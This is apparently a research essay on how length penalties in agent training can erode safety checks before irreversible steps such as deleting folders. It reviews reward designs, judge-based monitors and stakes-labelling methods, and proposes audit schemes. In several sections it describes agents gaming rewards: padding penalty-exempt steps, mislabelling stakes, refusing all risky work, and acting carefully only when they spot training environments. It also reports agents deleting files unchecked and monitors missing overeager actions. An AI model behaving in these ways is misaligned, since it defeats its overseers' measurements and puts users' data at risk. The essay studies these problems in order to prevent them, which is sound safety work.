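CARE handles the deletion of a check best of the published rules here. Suppose four attempts check, four don't, and all eight are otherwise the same length. In about 92% of groups, all eight succeed, so d is 0 and the check isn't penalised. In about 8%, an unchecked attempt fails and the rule rewards length. The rule penalises length in fewer than 1% of groups. An agent trained this way would keep the check even with a recorded loss of 1.

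This works only if the check is the reason some attempts are longer. In a real job, an attempt may be long because the agent got lost in a difficult part. If such attempts fail more often, d is −1 for the whole job, and a 500-token check lowers the reward by 0.08 at the 6,144-token maximum that He and colleagues used. The signal is also noisy. When 16 attempts gave one direction, a random eight of them gave the same direction only about three-quarters of the time. And if the checker can't detect that the agent deleted the wrong folder, the longer and shorter halves tie, so the rule neither encourages nor discourages checking.

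### A price that adjusts itself

A fixed price is hard to choose because its effect changes as the model learns. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *LEASH*, set a target for average length instead and let training find the price. An attempt earns 1 if it is right and −1 if it is wrong, minus

λ × (tokens ÷ target − 1)

if it exceeds the target. Attempts below the target pay nothing, and the reward never falls below −1. After each update, λ rises if the average length was above the target and falls if it was below. This is a standard way to maximise one quantity while holding another to a limit. λ acts as the price of breaking the limit.

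A 1.5-billion-parameter model with a target of 4,000 tokens wrote 62.7% less on competition mathematics and gained 0.8 points of accuracy. A stronger 4-billion-parameter model had less unnecessary text to cut. It lost 1.0 point of accuracy while writing 26% less at a target of 12,000 tokens, and 5.5 points while writing 38% less at 8,000. The self-adjusting length penalty beat a fixed one at the 12,000-token target but made almost no difference at 8,000.

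This penalty doesn't apply to a deletion job that stays under the target. Because a failed deletion loses 2 points instead of 1, the check adds 0.036 to the expected reward. Once a longer job has passed a 4,000-token target, the same check also reduces the reward by 0.125 × λ, so it is worthwhile only while λ is below about 0.29.

Which side of that line λ falls on doesn't depend on the deletion. If the agent's other work is hard to shorten, the average stays above the target and λ keeps rising. The penalty for checking a folder then increases because of the tokens the agent uses on other work. An agent that reaches its risky step late in a long job, as in the clean-up example, is most exposed to this problem.

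### Charging individual stretches of reasoning

The rules so far penalise every token in an attempt at the same rate. *APR* (2026) criticises difficulty-based penalties because they can't distinguish redundant passages from necessary ones. Some newer methods try to make that distinction.

SWAP, from Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, works as follows:

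1. Cut the reasoning into chunks of about 350 tokens.
2. After each chunk, measure the log-probability that the model gives to the correct answer. The increase is that chunk's gain.
3. If the attempt is longer than the median correct attempt in its group, calculate a total penalty from the excess.
4. Divide the penalty among the chunks in proportion to exp(−gain ÷ τ), so that chunks with little gain pay most. The constant τ sets how sharply the shares differ.

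The method also rewards chunks for making progress, and it applies both signals only to correct attempts. On five mathematics benchmarks, it shortened a 1.5-billion-parameter model's reasoning by 64.3% and raised its accuracy from 47.7% to 53.4%. Spreading the same penalty evenly gave the same accuracy but used a third more tokens. With the progress rewards and no length penalty, accuracy reached 52.5%. Aiming the penalty at low-gain chunks therefore saved tokens, but most of the accuracy gain did not depend on it.

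*On-Policy Supervised Fine-Tuning for Efficient Reasoning* (2026) argues more generally that some complicated reward designs are poorly suited to efficient reasoning and that simpler methods can work as well.

To use SWAP on an agent, a developer might measure the probability of the right action at each step instead of the probability of one final answer. The table compares two chunks from a job that includes a logic puzzle and the deletion. The probabilities are invented, and τ is 1.

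| Chunk | Probability of the right action, before and after | Gain | Share of the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working out the puzzle | 30% to 95% | 1.15 | 24% |
| Checking the folder | 98% to 99.8% | 0.018 | 76% |

The check receives three times the puzzle's share of the penalty because the agent was already likely to do the right thing. If the check had raised a reasonable doubt before finding nothing wrong, its gain would be negative and its share larger still. Like RACE's removal test, the method protects the one check in 50 that finds a problem but penalizes the other 49 as low-value text.

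*Giving Credit Where It's Due* (2026) is more promising for this purpose. It maps which reasoning steps depend on earlier ones and passes credit back from the final answer. A correct step can still count as redundant if nothing depends on it. If the agent writes "the folder holds only old exports, so I can delete it", the deletion visibly depends on the check, however likely it was beforehand. But if the agent checks, finds nothing and moves on without mentioning the result, the check looks redundant. The method also weighs each step by whether it moves the reasoning towards the correct answer, which could bring back SWAP's problem.

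*Step-GRPO* (2026) counts steps more crudely, by counting the trigger words in a response. Correct answers earn a bonus for having fewer trigger words than average. A long check without a trigger word would add nothing to the count, while a short check with one might add a full step. If the list includes hesitation words like "wait", the rule discourages the sentence in which an agent stops to ask whether a backup exists.

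### A proposal: make deliberation free before high-stakes steps

All these rules set the price from accuracy, length or confidence. A rule that took account of stakes could simply stop charging for tokens at high-stakes steps:

reward = (1 if the task succeeds, 0 if not) − p × (tokens outside high-stakes steps).

This proposal is derived from the worked example and has not been tested. It changes the check's payoff from −0.032 to +0.018 by removing the length penalty on the check while keeping its benefit.

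The exemption also deals with the problems of group scoring. When all eight attempts succeed and differ only in whether they checked, they now earn the same reward. GRPO then has no difference to magnify, so the update would not change an agent's existing habit of checking. Any difference in reward would come from a failure.

However, the incentive to start checking is weak. It comes only from the rare groups in which an unchecked deletion fails, and it disappears if the checker doesn't detect the damage. Under an exemption, an agent with no habit of checking might not develop one during training.

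The exemption also encourages padding. Moving 1,000 tokens of ordinary planning into an exempt step avoids a penalty of 0.1, more than five times what the agent gains from the check itself. An agent might learn to plan the rest of its job just before a deletion. It might even delete a temporary file it could have left alone, because doing so opens a step where thinking isn't penalized. Gan and colleagues saw something similar when their models reasoned at length inside answers that counted as direct.

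A reduced penalty would be harder to exploit than a full exemption. The check breaks even at a penalty of 0.000036 per token, about a third of the ordinary penalty. At 0.00002 per token, the check adds a net 0.008 to the reward, while 3,000 tokens of padding subtract 0.06. The agent would still have an incentive to move text to where the reduced penalty applies. A cap on the number of tokens that receive the reduced penalty would limit how much the agent could gain.

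The timing of a check also matters. An agent might sensibly inspect a folder ten steps before deleting it, but a rule that exempts only the deletion step from the length penalty would still penalize the inspection. Developers could also exempt any earlier text that examines the same folder, though this would make labelling more complicated.

### A proposal: save tokens within a limit on harm

What a developer really wants is the shortest agent that is safe enough. Stated directly, the aim is to minimise average tokens, subject to a minimum success rate and a maximum rate of harm at high-stakes steps. The method behind Leash suggests a way to train for this, with harm in place of length:

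reward = (1 if the task succeeds, 0 if not) − p × tokens − μ × (1 if the step did harm, 0 if not).

In this scheme, which is also a proposal, μ rises after each update if the measured rate of harm was above the limit and falls if it was below.

If the limit is 1%, an agent that never checks exceeds it by deleting the wrong folder 2% of the time, so μ rises. Once μ passes about 1.8, a wrong deletion lowers the reward by about 2.8 in total, and checking becomes worthwhile. The developer only has to decide how often losing a folder is tolerable, not whether a lost folder is worth 100 completed tasks. Most people would find that easier, though a carelessly chosen limit is no better than a carelessly chosen penalty.

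The agent would check only as often as the limit required. Checking 56% of deletions brings the rate down to exactly 1%, so the agent that complies using the fewest tokens doesn't check the other 44%. That is acceptable if those are the safest deletions, and the limit gives the agent some reason to learn which ones are safest. At a limit of 1 in 1,000, checking every deletion isn't enough, because this check still lets through 2 in 1,000. The agent would need a better check, or it could ask the user. It could also meet the limit by refusing every deletion, so the rule also needs a minimum success rate.

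Developers would have to leave out GRPO's division by the spread of rewards, which would cancel most of the effect of raising μ.

The greater difficulty is collecting enough data. If an agent's true rate of harm is h, the probability that it completes n high-stakes steps without harm is (1 − h)ⁿ. If h is 1 in 1,000, that probability falls to 5% when n reaches 2,995. A developer therefore needs about 3,000 steps with no harm to say with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1 in 1,000. If one step does harm, the developer needs about 4,700.

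Those numbers apply to one fixed version of an agent, and training changes the agent with every update. Leash can measure length precisely on every attempt, but at the limit, a batch with 1,000 high-stakes steps would contain only about one harmful step, and quite often none or three. Changes in μ would therefore mostly be due to chance. Averaging over many batches would reduce this noise, but the average would then reflect older versions of the agent.

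Pooling different kinds of step can also hide a careless habit. Suppose one high-stakes step in 20 is a deletion, and the agent never checks deletions, so 2% of them go wrong. If it handles every other step perfectly, its overall failure rate is only 1 in 1,000. The limit would therefore have to hold for each kind of step separately. With 20 kinds, showing that all of them meet it would take about 60,000 harm-free steps, almost all of them necessarily in simulation.

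A developer could apply the same limit without changing the reward. They could train several versions of the agent with different per-token penalties, test each on a few thousand high-stakes steps, and release the passing version that uses the fewest tokens. The test set has to be fresh, and the number of versions tested has to be small. An agent that does harm on 1 in 1,000 steps has a 5% chance of completing 3,000 steps without doing any. If a developer tests ten such versions, the chance that at least one passes is 40%.

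### The designs compared

| Design | What trainers must measure | What it protects | How it can fail or be gamed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lazy length penalty | Correctness, length and batch accuracy | Checks shorter than the tolerance | Ever-shorter successes pull the tolerance down |
| GRPO-λ | Success rates within a batch | Reasoning on harder questions | Easy steps carry the whole penalty |
| Adaptive Length Penalty | Success rate on each question | Reasoning on harder questions | Easy steps pay the highest price |
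| CARE | Accuracy of shorter and longer attempts | Checks that visibly prevent failures | Filler earns reward when longer attempts do better |
| Leash | Average length | Checks in jobs below the target | The agent uses up its allowance before the risky step |
| SWAP | Confidence after each chunk | Reasoning that changes the answer | Text that states a conclusion early earns the credit |
| Token exemption (proposal) | Which steps are high-stakes | All deliberation before them | The agent moves other thinking there or creates such steps |
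| Harm limit (proposal) | Harm over thousands of high-stakes steps | As much checking as the limit requires | The agent refuses risky work or offsets it with many safe steps |

The two proposals would work better together. If deliberation before a deletion carried little or no length penalty, the benefit of checking would already outweigh its penalty at μ = 0. Training would then push the agent towards checking every time, instead of 56% of the time, the rate that meets a 1% limit with the smallest length penalty. The harm term could supply the stronger incentive that an exemption lacks, and a cap on exempt tokens would limit padding. Neither proposal would help with a dangerous step that the training environment had labelled as ordinary.

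## Teaching the agent to recognise high-stakes steps

Trainers can reduce the length penalty on reasoning before high-stakes steps only if they can identify those steps. The label could come from a fixed list of tools, a separate judge model, a simulation of the action's effects, or the agent itself. Researchers and companies have built versions of all four, but mostly to decide when an agent should stop or ask, so the published error rates are only a rough guide to how well each would work for adjusting length penalties.

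In a simulation in *CASEL* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2026), agents took 20 actions per task, and a controller chose which actions got extra scrutiny, such as a check, a trial run or human approval. When the controller ranked actions by their chance of failure, which amounts to difficulty, 14.75% of tasks contained a seriously harmful mistake. When it multiplied that chance by the estimated damage, with the same amount of computing, 5.82% did. The researchers assumed how well each kind of scrutiny works and gave the controller noisy but roughly correct damage estimates. The result therefore supports using stakes labels but doesn't show how to get them.

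### Fixed labels on tools

A fixed list is the easiest way to tell an agent which steps are high-stakes, and the agent can't dispute it. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sorts 536 tools into five classes by how fully someone could undo a successful call. The lowest class covers calls that only read data. The highest includes any call that sends content to outsiders and any call the software doesn't recognise.

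Different ways of labelling the same tools often give different results. Many tools come with hints from their makers, such as "read-only" or "destructive". Of the 481 tools with comparable hints, 118 had hints that implied a different class from the one on the list. Sufi also reviewed a sample with AI assistance and gave 148 ratings, of which 75 matched the list, 67 were higher and six were lower. Neither comparison gives an error rate, because the list is a draft and the reviewer helped to write the paper. Some of the differences came from unsettled questions, such as whether to count every outsider who might have seen a change.

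A bigger difficulty is that stakes often depend more on the situation than on the tool. Waghmare and Sufi set three conditions for exact restoration: a full record of the earlier state exists, the agent can write it back without anyone's help, and no outsider has seen or acted on the change. The agent can't tell from the name of a delete command whether any of these conditions is met. Their software can lower a tool's class for narrowly defined uses, but even that takes care, because a database query that begins with SELECT normally only reads data but may call a function that changes it.

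Rules that match words make cruder errors. *SafeClaw-R*, a safety system for personal assistants, wrongly blocked or held up 7 of 205 safe operations in Google Workspace. According to *SafeClaw-R* (2026), one cause was that rules about drafts matched the noun regardless of the verb, so "discard drafts" counted as risky.

### A separate judge

A judge model can take the situation into account, and the agent's length penalty doesn't discourage the judge from thinking, because the judge's text isn't part of the agent's output. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a judge that decides whether to allow an action before it runs. The judge reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so the agent can't talk the judge into a decision.

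The judge first makes a quick decision to allow or block, and is instructed to block when in doubt. If it decides to block, it reconsiders the decision with longer reasoning. Anthropic tested both stages on 10,000 ordinary tool calls by its employees and on 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted.

| Stage | Ordinary calls blocked | Overeager actions missed |
|---|---|---|
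| Quick answer only | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Quick answer, then reasoning | 0.4% | 17% |

With only 52 cases, the true miss rate of the full process could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. But in most of the misses Anthropic examined, the judge had noticed the danger and wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. A stakes label doesn't depend on consent, since deleting a folder is just as permanent when the user asked for it. The judge may therefore fail to recognise high stakes less than 17% of the time.

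The quick stage might work better than the full process for deciding which steps to exempt from a length penalty. In a product, a false alarm interrupts somebody's work, whereas in training it only exempts an ordinary step from the penalty. Suppose 1 step in 100 is high-stakes and the error rates in the table apply. Out of 10,000 steps, the quick stage would flag 93 of the 100 high-stakes ones and about 840 ordinary ones. About nine in ten flags would be wrong, but the trainers could still penalise long thinking at over 90% of steps.

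People reviewing actions one at a time would probably do worse than the judge. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a study in which each of 1,053 paid testers saw one clearly dangerous command among ordinary permission requests. The testers caught 13.6% of these commands, while the judge blocked 89%. The testers' catch rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic was testing its own product, and the commands were chosen to be obviously dangerous, but the gap is very large. Specialists labelling saved steps without time pressure might do much better than these testers.

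The judge is weaker where the stakes depend on facts missing from its input. The input excludes tool results, so the judge couldn't take into account that a search for backups had found none. Anthropic has added some of these facts. The input now includes whether there is any unsaved programming work to lose before a command that could discard it, and whether the destination is public or private before the agent sends code elsewhere.

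Some actions also bypass the judge, so it never rates them. Claude Code lets the agent edit files inside the current project without consulting the judge, because programmers can review those edits through version control. Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* summarises an outside test in which the system missed 81% of the risky actions across 128 scenarios, many of them carried out through such edits. The testers made the scenarios deliberately ambiguous, so the figure is a poor guide to ordinary use, but it suggests that exempting a whole kind of action can remove much of a judge's benefit.

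Training a judge on the wrong material causes the opposite error. *Parallax* (2026) reports that the Parallax safety system, tested at its strictest setting, blocked 18 of 50 legitimate actions. Fourteen of those blocks came from a classifier that had been trained to detect malicious instructions in text and labelled ordinary file writes, deletions and emails as attacks with complete confidence. The default setting bypassed that classifier for the actions it tended to misclassify, and blocked none of the 50.

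### Simulated consequences

The most direct way to learn what an action would do is to try it on a copy of the environment. This is hard in deployment, but training environments are usually simulations already. Trainers could copy the environment just before a deletion, run the deletion in the copy, and label the step by whether it removed anything the user needs. The agent would never see the result, so it would still have to check for itself.

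*POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) describes the closest published system, which does not go this far. The system uses hand-written relations between tools to look for a sequence of tool calls that would undo a proposed action. It scores each undo step from 0 to 1, takes the lowest score as the score for the whole sequence, and blocks the action if that score is below 0.8.

They tested six agents on simulated customer service for an airline, a shop and a telecoms company. The average task reward rose in only 8 of the 18 combinations of agent and company. Four of the weaker agents gained 0.11 to 0.18 on the airline tasks, but the reward for one stronger agent, gpt-oss-120B, fell from 0.455 to 0.213 on the shop tasks. One likely reason is that customers legitimately ask for things that are hard to undo, and the system blocks some of these requests. Task reward doesn't measure prevented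 harm, so we can't tell from these results how accurately the system judges stakes. Its mistakes would matter less if it were used to set the length penalty, because wrongly labelling a step as high-stakes would lower the penalty on the agent's thinking instead of blocking the customer's request.

Finding a way to undo an action doesn't prove that undoing it is harmless. In one set of experiments, Waghmare and Sufi changed a file or database again after the agent's action, as a colleague might. Restoring a saved copy of the file brought back its earlier contents but destroyed the later edits. Removing a database table that the agent had created also removed a row added since, and the database then looked exactly as it had at the start. A simulation that only compared the state before the action with the state after the undo would have recorded no harm.

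### The agent's own estimate

The agent has more information than any outside judge about what it has seen and what it plans to do, and it can state the stakes in a few words. But models often have general knowledge of a danger and don't apply it when they act.

In *LM Agents May Fail to Act on Their Own Risk Knowledge*, Tang, Li and colleagues (2025) tested this in three ways on 328 risky situations. One of their examples closely resembles the folder deletion discussed above. A user with a nearly full disk asks the agent to free up space, and the agent deletes files without checking whether they are important.

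| What the model had to do | Share passing, depending on the model |
|---|---|
| Say whether a general description of the action was risky | Over 98% |
| Say whether the full record of the action was risky | 60% to 88% |
| Continue the task safely from just before the action | 5% to 26% |

The last row probably overstates the problem, because the researchers collected situations in which some agent had already done something risky. The models also date from 2023 to early 2025. Since every situation was risky, a model that always answered "yes" would have scored perfectly on the first two tests, so these results don't show how often models raise false alarms.

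The same models did much better when they reviewed an action separately. When a second copy of Claude 3.5 Sonnet criticised proposed actions, using a short general description of each, the agent's rate of safe behaviour rose from 18.3% to 79.6%. The model apparently already had much of the ability to judge the risk but wasn't using it while working as the agent.

Researchers can also estimate perceived risk from a model's internal activity, which requires no extra text from the agent. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) reports classifiers that predicted the risk level of a tool call just before it happened, with about 90% accuracy in two models. That figure overstates how well they detect high-risk calls, because most calls were low-risk. The classifiers labelled about a quarter of the high-risk calls as low-risk (17 of 69 in one model and 21 of 89 in the other).

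Agents' forecasts about their own work also tend to be too optimistic. In *BAGEN*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked five models partway through tasks how much more money, time or computation they would need. Underestimates outnumbered overestimates in all 20 combinations of model and environment. On tasks that eventually failed, the models usually recognised that they would fail only in the last fifth of the work. An agent that is too optimistic about finishing could easily be too optimistic about what a deletion will destroy, although estimating a budget is different from judging stakes.

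Training did improve some of these forecasts. A small model's accuracy at predicting whether it could finish rose from 25.5% to about 90% after it learned from examples. On a puzzle game, reinforcement learning helped further when it followed such examples, but training collapsed without them. A developer teaching an agent to rate stakes might also do well to start with labelled examples, and to avoid copying Yin and Feng's deliberately optimistic estimates, because those suit mistakes that the agent can correct.

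### When the agent's label sets its token price

An agent that labels its own steps has an incentive to mislabel them if the label affects its reward. Suppose the agent must make the 500-token check, under the usual length penalty, on any step it labels high-stakes, but can skip the check on steps it labels routine. Labelling the deletion as routine then avoids a penalty of 0.05. If high-stakes steps are instead exempt from the length penalty, the agent gains by labelling every step high-stakes and doing its ordinary planning there without penalty. The agent doesn't need to intend to deceive, because training reinforces whichever label tends to come with more reward.

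Audits can make false labels unprofitable. The arithmetic here uses invented numbers and comes from no published study. Suppose trainers examine a random 5% of the steps that the agent labels routine, and subtract a penalty F for each high-stakes step they find:

average cost of a false label = 0.05 × F.

The false label saves 0.05, so F must exceed 1, the full reward for completing a task. If the auditors miss 17% of the false labels they examine, F must exceed about 1.2. Counting the 0.018 gained because the check prevents failures would lower the first threshold from 1 to 0.64.

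That calculation assumes the agent is sure the step is high-stakes. If it instead estimates a probability q, labelling the step routine carries an average penalty of 0.05 × q × F, and flagging it carries the 0.05 penalty for the check. Flagging is the better choice whenever q is above 1 ÷ F. The agent therefore flags steps it rates more than 50% likely to be high-stakes when F is 2, and more than 1% likely when F is 100. A developer who keeps raising F to catch more false labels will eventually get an agent that calls nearly everything high-stakes.

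The problem is worse if flagged thinking is free, because flagging then costs nothing and any penalty at all makes it the safe answer. A charge G for each false alarm limits this. If trainers audit flagged and unflagged steps at the same rate, the agent does best to flag a step only when

q > G ÷ (F + G).

With F at 2 and G at 0.1, the agent flags steps it considers more than about 5% likely to be high-stakes. If G equals F, that threshold rises to 50%. The ratio of F to G should reflect how much worse a missed danger is than a false alarm. G also has to outweigh any benefit from moving other work into flagged steps. If the agent can save 0.1 by flagging a step it knows is routine and doing 1,000 tokens of planning there, G must exceed 2 at a 5% audit rate.

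The usual form of GRPO could make these audits ineffective, however large the penalty. Suppose seven of eight otherwise identical rollouts call the deletion routine and skip the check, while the eighth flags it and loses some reward by running the check. There is a 70% chance that none of the seven is audited, in which case dividing by the standard deviation of the rewards gives the careful rollout a score of −2.65. Averaged over all outcomes, its score is still about −1.7 even if F is enormous. Trainers would have to drop the division or audit far more often.

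Frequent audits are realistic in environments that developers build themselves, because the developers already know what is at risk, such as which folder has a backup. If they audit every step, F only needs to exceed 0.05. The 5% audit rate suits steps taken from real work, where a person may have to work out what was at risk.

### Training environments where damage lasts

Dangerous mistakes are too rare in ordinary work for an agent to learn much from them. *The Agentic Blast Radius* (2026), a blog post about OpenAI's coding agents, cites the company's system card, which puts the rate of destructive behaviour in internal simulation at 0.003% for GPT-5.5 and 0.019% for its successor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Even the higher rate is only about one case in 5,300. For agents to learn from these mistakes, developers have to make the situations that lead to them much more common in training.

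OpenAI has done this for one kind of damage, the loss of a user's edits. According to its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), its coding models were more likely to attempt destructive actions when they came across edits the user had made during the job. OpenAI therefore added a simulated user who made conflicting edits during reinforcement learning, and rewarded the model for leaving those edits in place. A test of whether the code works could easily have missed their loss. OpenAI also changed the agent's instructions in the product, so better behaviour in use wouldn't be due to training alone.

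A training environment could go further by letting damage last from one task to the next. After freeing disk space, the agent might have to prepare a report from files in a folder it could have deleted. If a wrong deletion makes the agent fail the clean-up task and two later ones, the recorded loss is 3, just above the 2.8 at which the 500-token check becomes worthwhile. The ordinary success checker records these failures, so nobody has to decide what a lost folder is worth, but the trainers do have to add up the rewards for all three tasks when they score the deletion.

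If every deletion in training is harmful, though, an agent may learn never to delete anything, so the environments also need safe versions of the same steps. *AURA-Eval* (2026) describes pairs of scenarios that differ by a targeted change, such as in the available tools, the data involved or the scope of the action. In one scenario of each pair, the agent has a safe way to do what the user wants and should take it instead of refusing. Training on both would reward the agent for finding out which situation it is in.

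It is unclear how far caution learned this way would carry over to other work. OpenAI evaluated its training with a new test of whether the model preserves users' changes and avoids destructive actions, but a good score wouldn't show that the model had also become careful with payments. A developer could check this by training a model on deletions and overwritten files but not payments, then testing it on payments. The results of Tang and colleagues are a reason to expect gaps. They suggest that models may fail to apply their knowledge of risk because most of their safety training took place in conversations. But brevity learned on mathematics did spread to other tasks, so habits can transfer without training for it.

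Tidy folder names or a backup that is always missing might also let the agent recognise the training environments, and it could then be careful only there. Developers can look for this by comparing staged steps with similar steps from real sessions, replayed in a sandbox up to the moment before the command. If the agent checks much more often in the staged versions, its good scores probably overstate how careful it is in real use. The replayed steps must match the staged ones in difficulty and stakes, or the comparison will mostly reflect differences between the tasks.

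### Checking a model before and after a length penalty

After applying a length penalty, a developer can run a smaller version of the direct test proposed earlier, which compares steps that differ only in stakes. *DelegationBench* (2026) reports how often models went ahead with an action in 12 matched pairs whose two versions differed in stakes. High stakes lowered that rate by 65 percentage points for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, 42 for GPT-5.6 Sol and 15 for Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash. For Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, the rate did not change within any of the 12 pairs. A model would produce that result if it always acted or if it always asked, so the developer has to report both rates as well as the difference.

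For a length penalty, the comparison is between a copy of the model saved just before the penalised training and the model that came out of it, ideally alongside a third copy trained for as long without the penalty. The commands in each pair should be nearly identical:

| Command | Routine version | High-stakes version |
|---|---|---|
| Delete a folder | A complete backup exists | No backup exists |
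| Discard uncommitted changes to code | There are none | They include a day's work |
| Send code to a repository | It is private to the team | It is public |

The user's request shouldn't reveal the difference, but the agent should be able to discover it with one or two tool calls. The developer then measures three things.

To check whether the agent recognises the stakes, the developer stops separate copies of the session just before the command and asks the agent in each one whether the action is risky and whether anyone could undo it. Some of these copies should already contain the fact that matters, such as a failed search for backups, because it isn't fair to blame a model for misjudging something it had no way to know.

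**Deliberation** includes the hidden reasoning, the visible messages and any tool calls that inspect the situation, since the start of the task.

For the action, the developer records the command the agent tried to run, whether or not it worked. *AgentAbstain* (2026) warns that a simulated tool failure can look the same as an agent's decision to hold back.

Some copies should also include a reminder to consider the stakes before acting. Together, the measurements can distinguish the three ways an agent might end up skipping a check:

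| Result at the high-stakes step after the penalty | Effect of the reminder | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| The agent calls the step safe and skips the check | Small | It misjudges the stakes |
| It calls the step risky when asked, but skips the check | The check returns | It never rates the step unprompted |
| It calls the step risky when asked, but skips the check | Small | It knows the stakes and goes ahead anyway |
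| It still checks, and thinks less only at the routine step | None needed | It has learned to save tokens in the right place |

These explanations apply only to changes from the earlier copy, since a model may have had the same fault before the penalty.

Some existing results resemble individual rows of the table. In safety tests by Tang and colleagues, adding safety guidelines to the prompt raised DeepSeek-R1's rate of safe behaviour from 15.6% to 69.2%, as one would expect if the model hadn't been considering the risk before. Llama 3.1 70B's rate rose only from 4.9% to 16.5%. The guidelines may have taught the models something new as well as reminding them of the risk, so a cleaner test would mention the stakes without saying what to do.

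Models can also state a risk correctly and then make a choice that contradicts it. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* reports 64 conversations in which Qwen3.5-27B, with thinking on, first judged separately how much a delay would harm each of two things, such as a dog and a phone in one scene. It always said that the subject it might want to protect, such as the dog, faced less risk, but it still chose to protect that subject 58% of the time. These models weren't necessarily trained with a length penalty, so the results show only that the patterns occur.

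A transcript alone is often not enough to distinguish the three explanations. In one case in *AgentAbstain*, Gemini 3 Flash followed an instruction to delete everything in a documents folder and reported success, without mentioning that the deletion was permanent. Any of the three would fit. A classifier trained on internal activity could help distinguish a model that never considered the risk from one that knew about it, without asking a question that prompts the model to think about the risk. The developer would need to retrain the classifier for each copy of the model, because training can change how a model represents risk.

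Twelve pairs are enough to find a large difference in one model, but few for comparing two models. With the exact test used in *DelegationBench*, a result is statistically significant only if at least six pairs change in one direction and none in the other. If the earlier copy checked before 90% of high-stakes steps and the penalised one before 80%, a developer would need about 200 attempts by each to have an 80% chance of detecting the drop. If the drop affected only deletions, they would need about 200 deletions from each copy.
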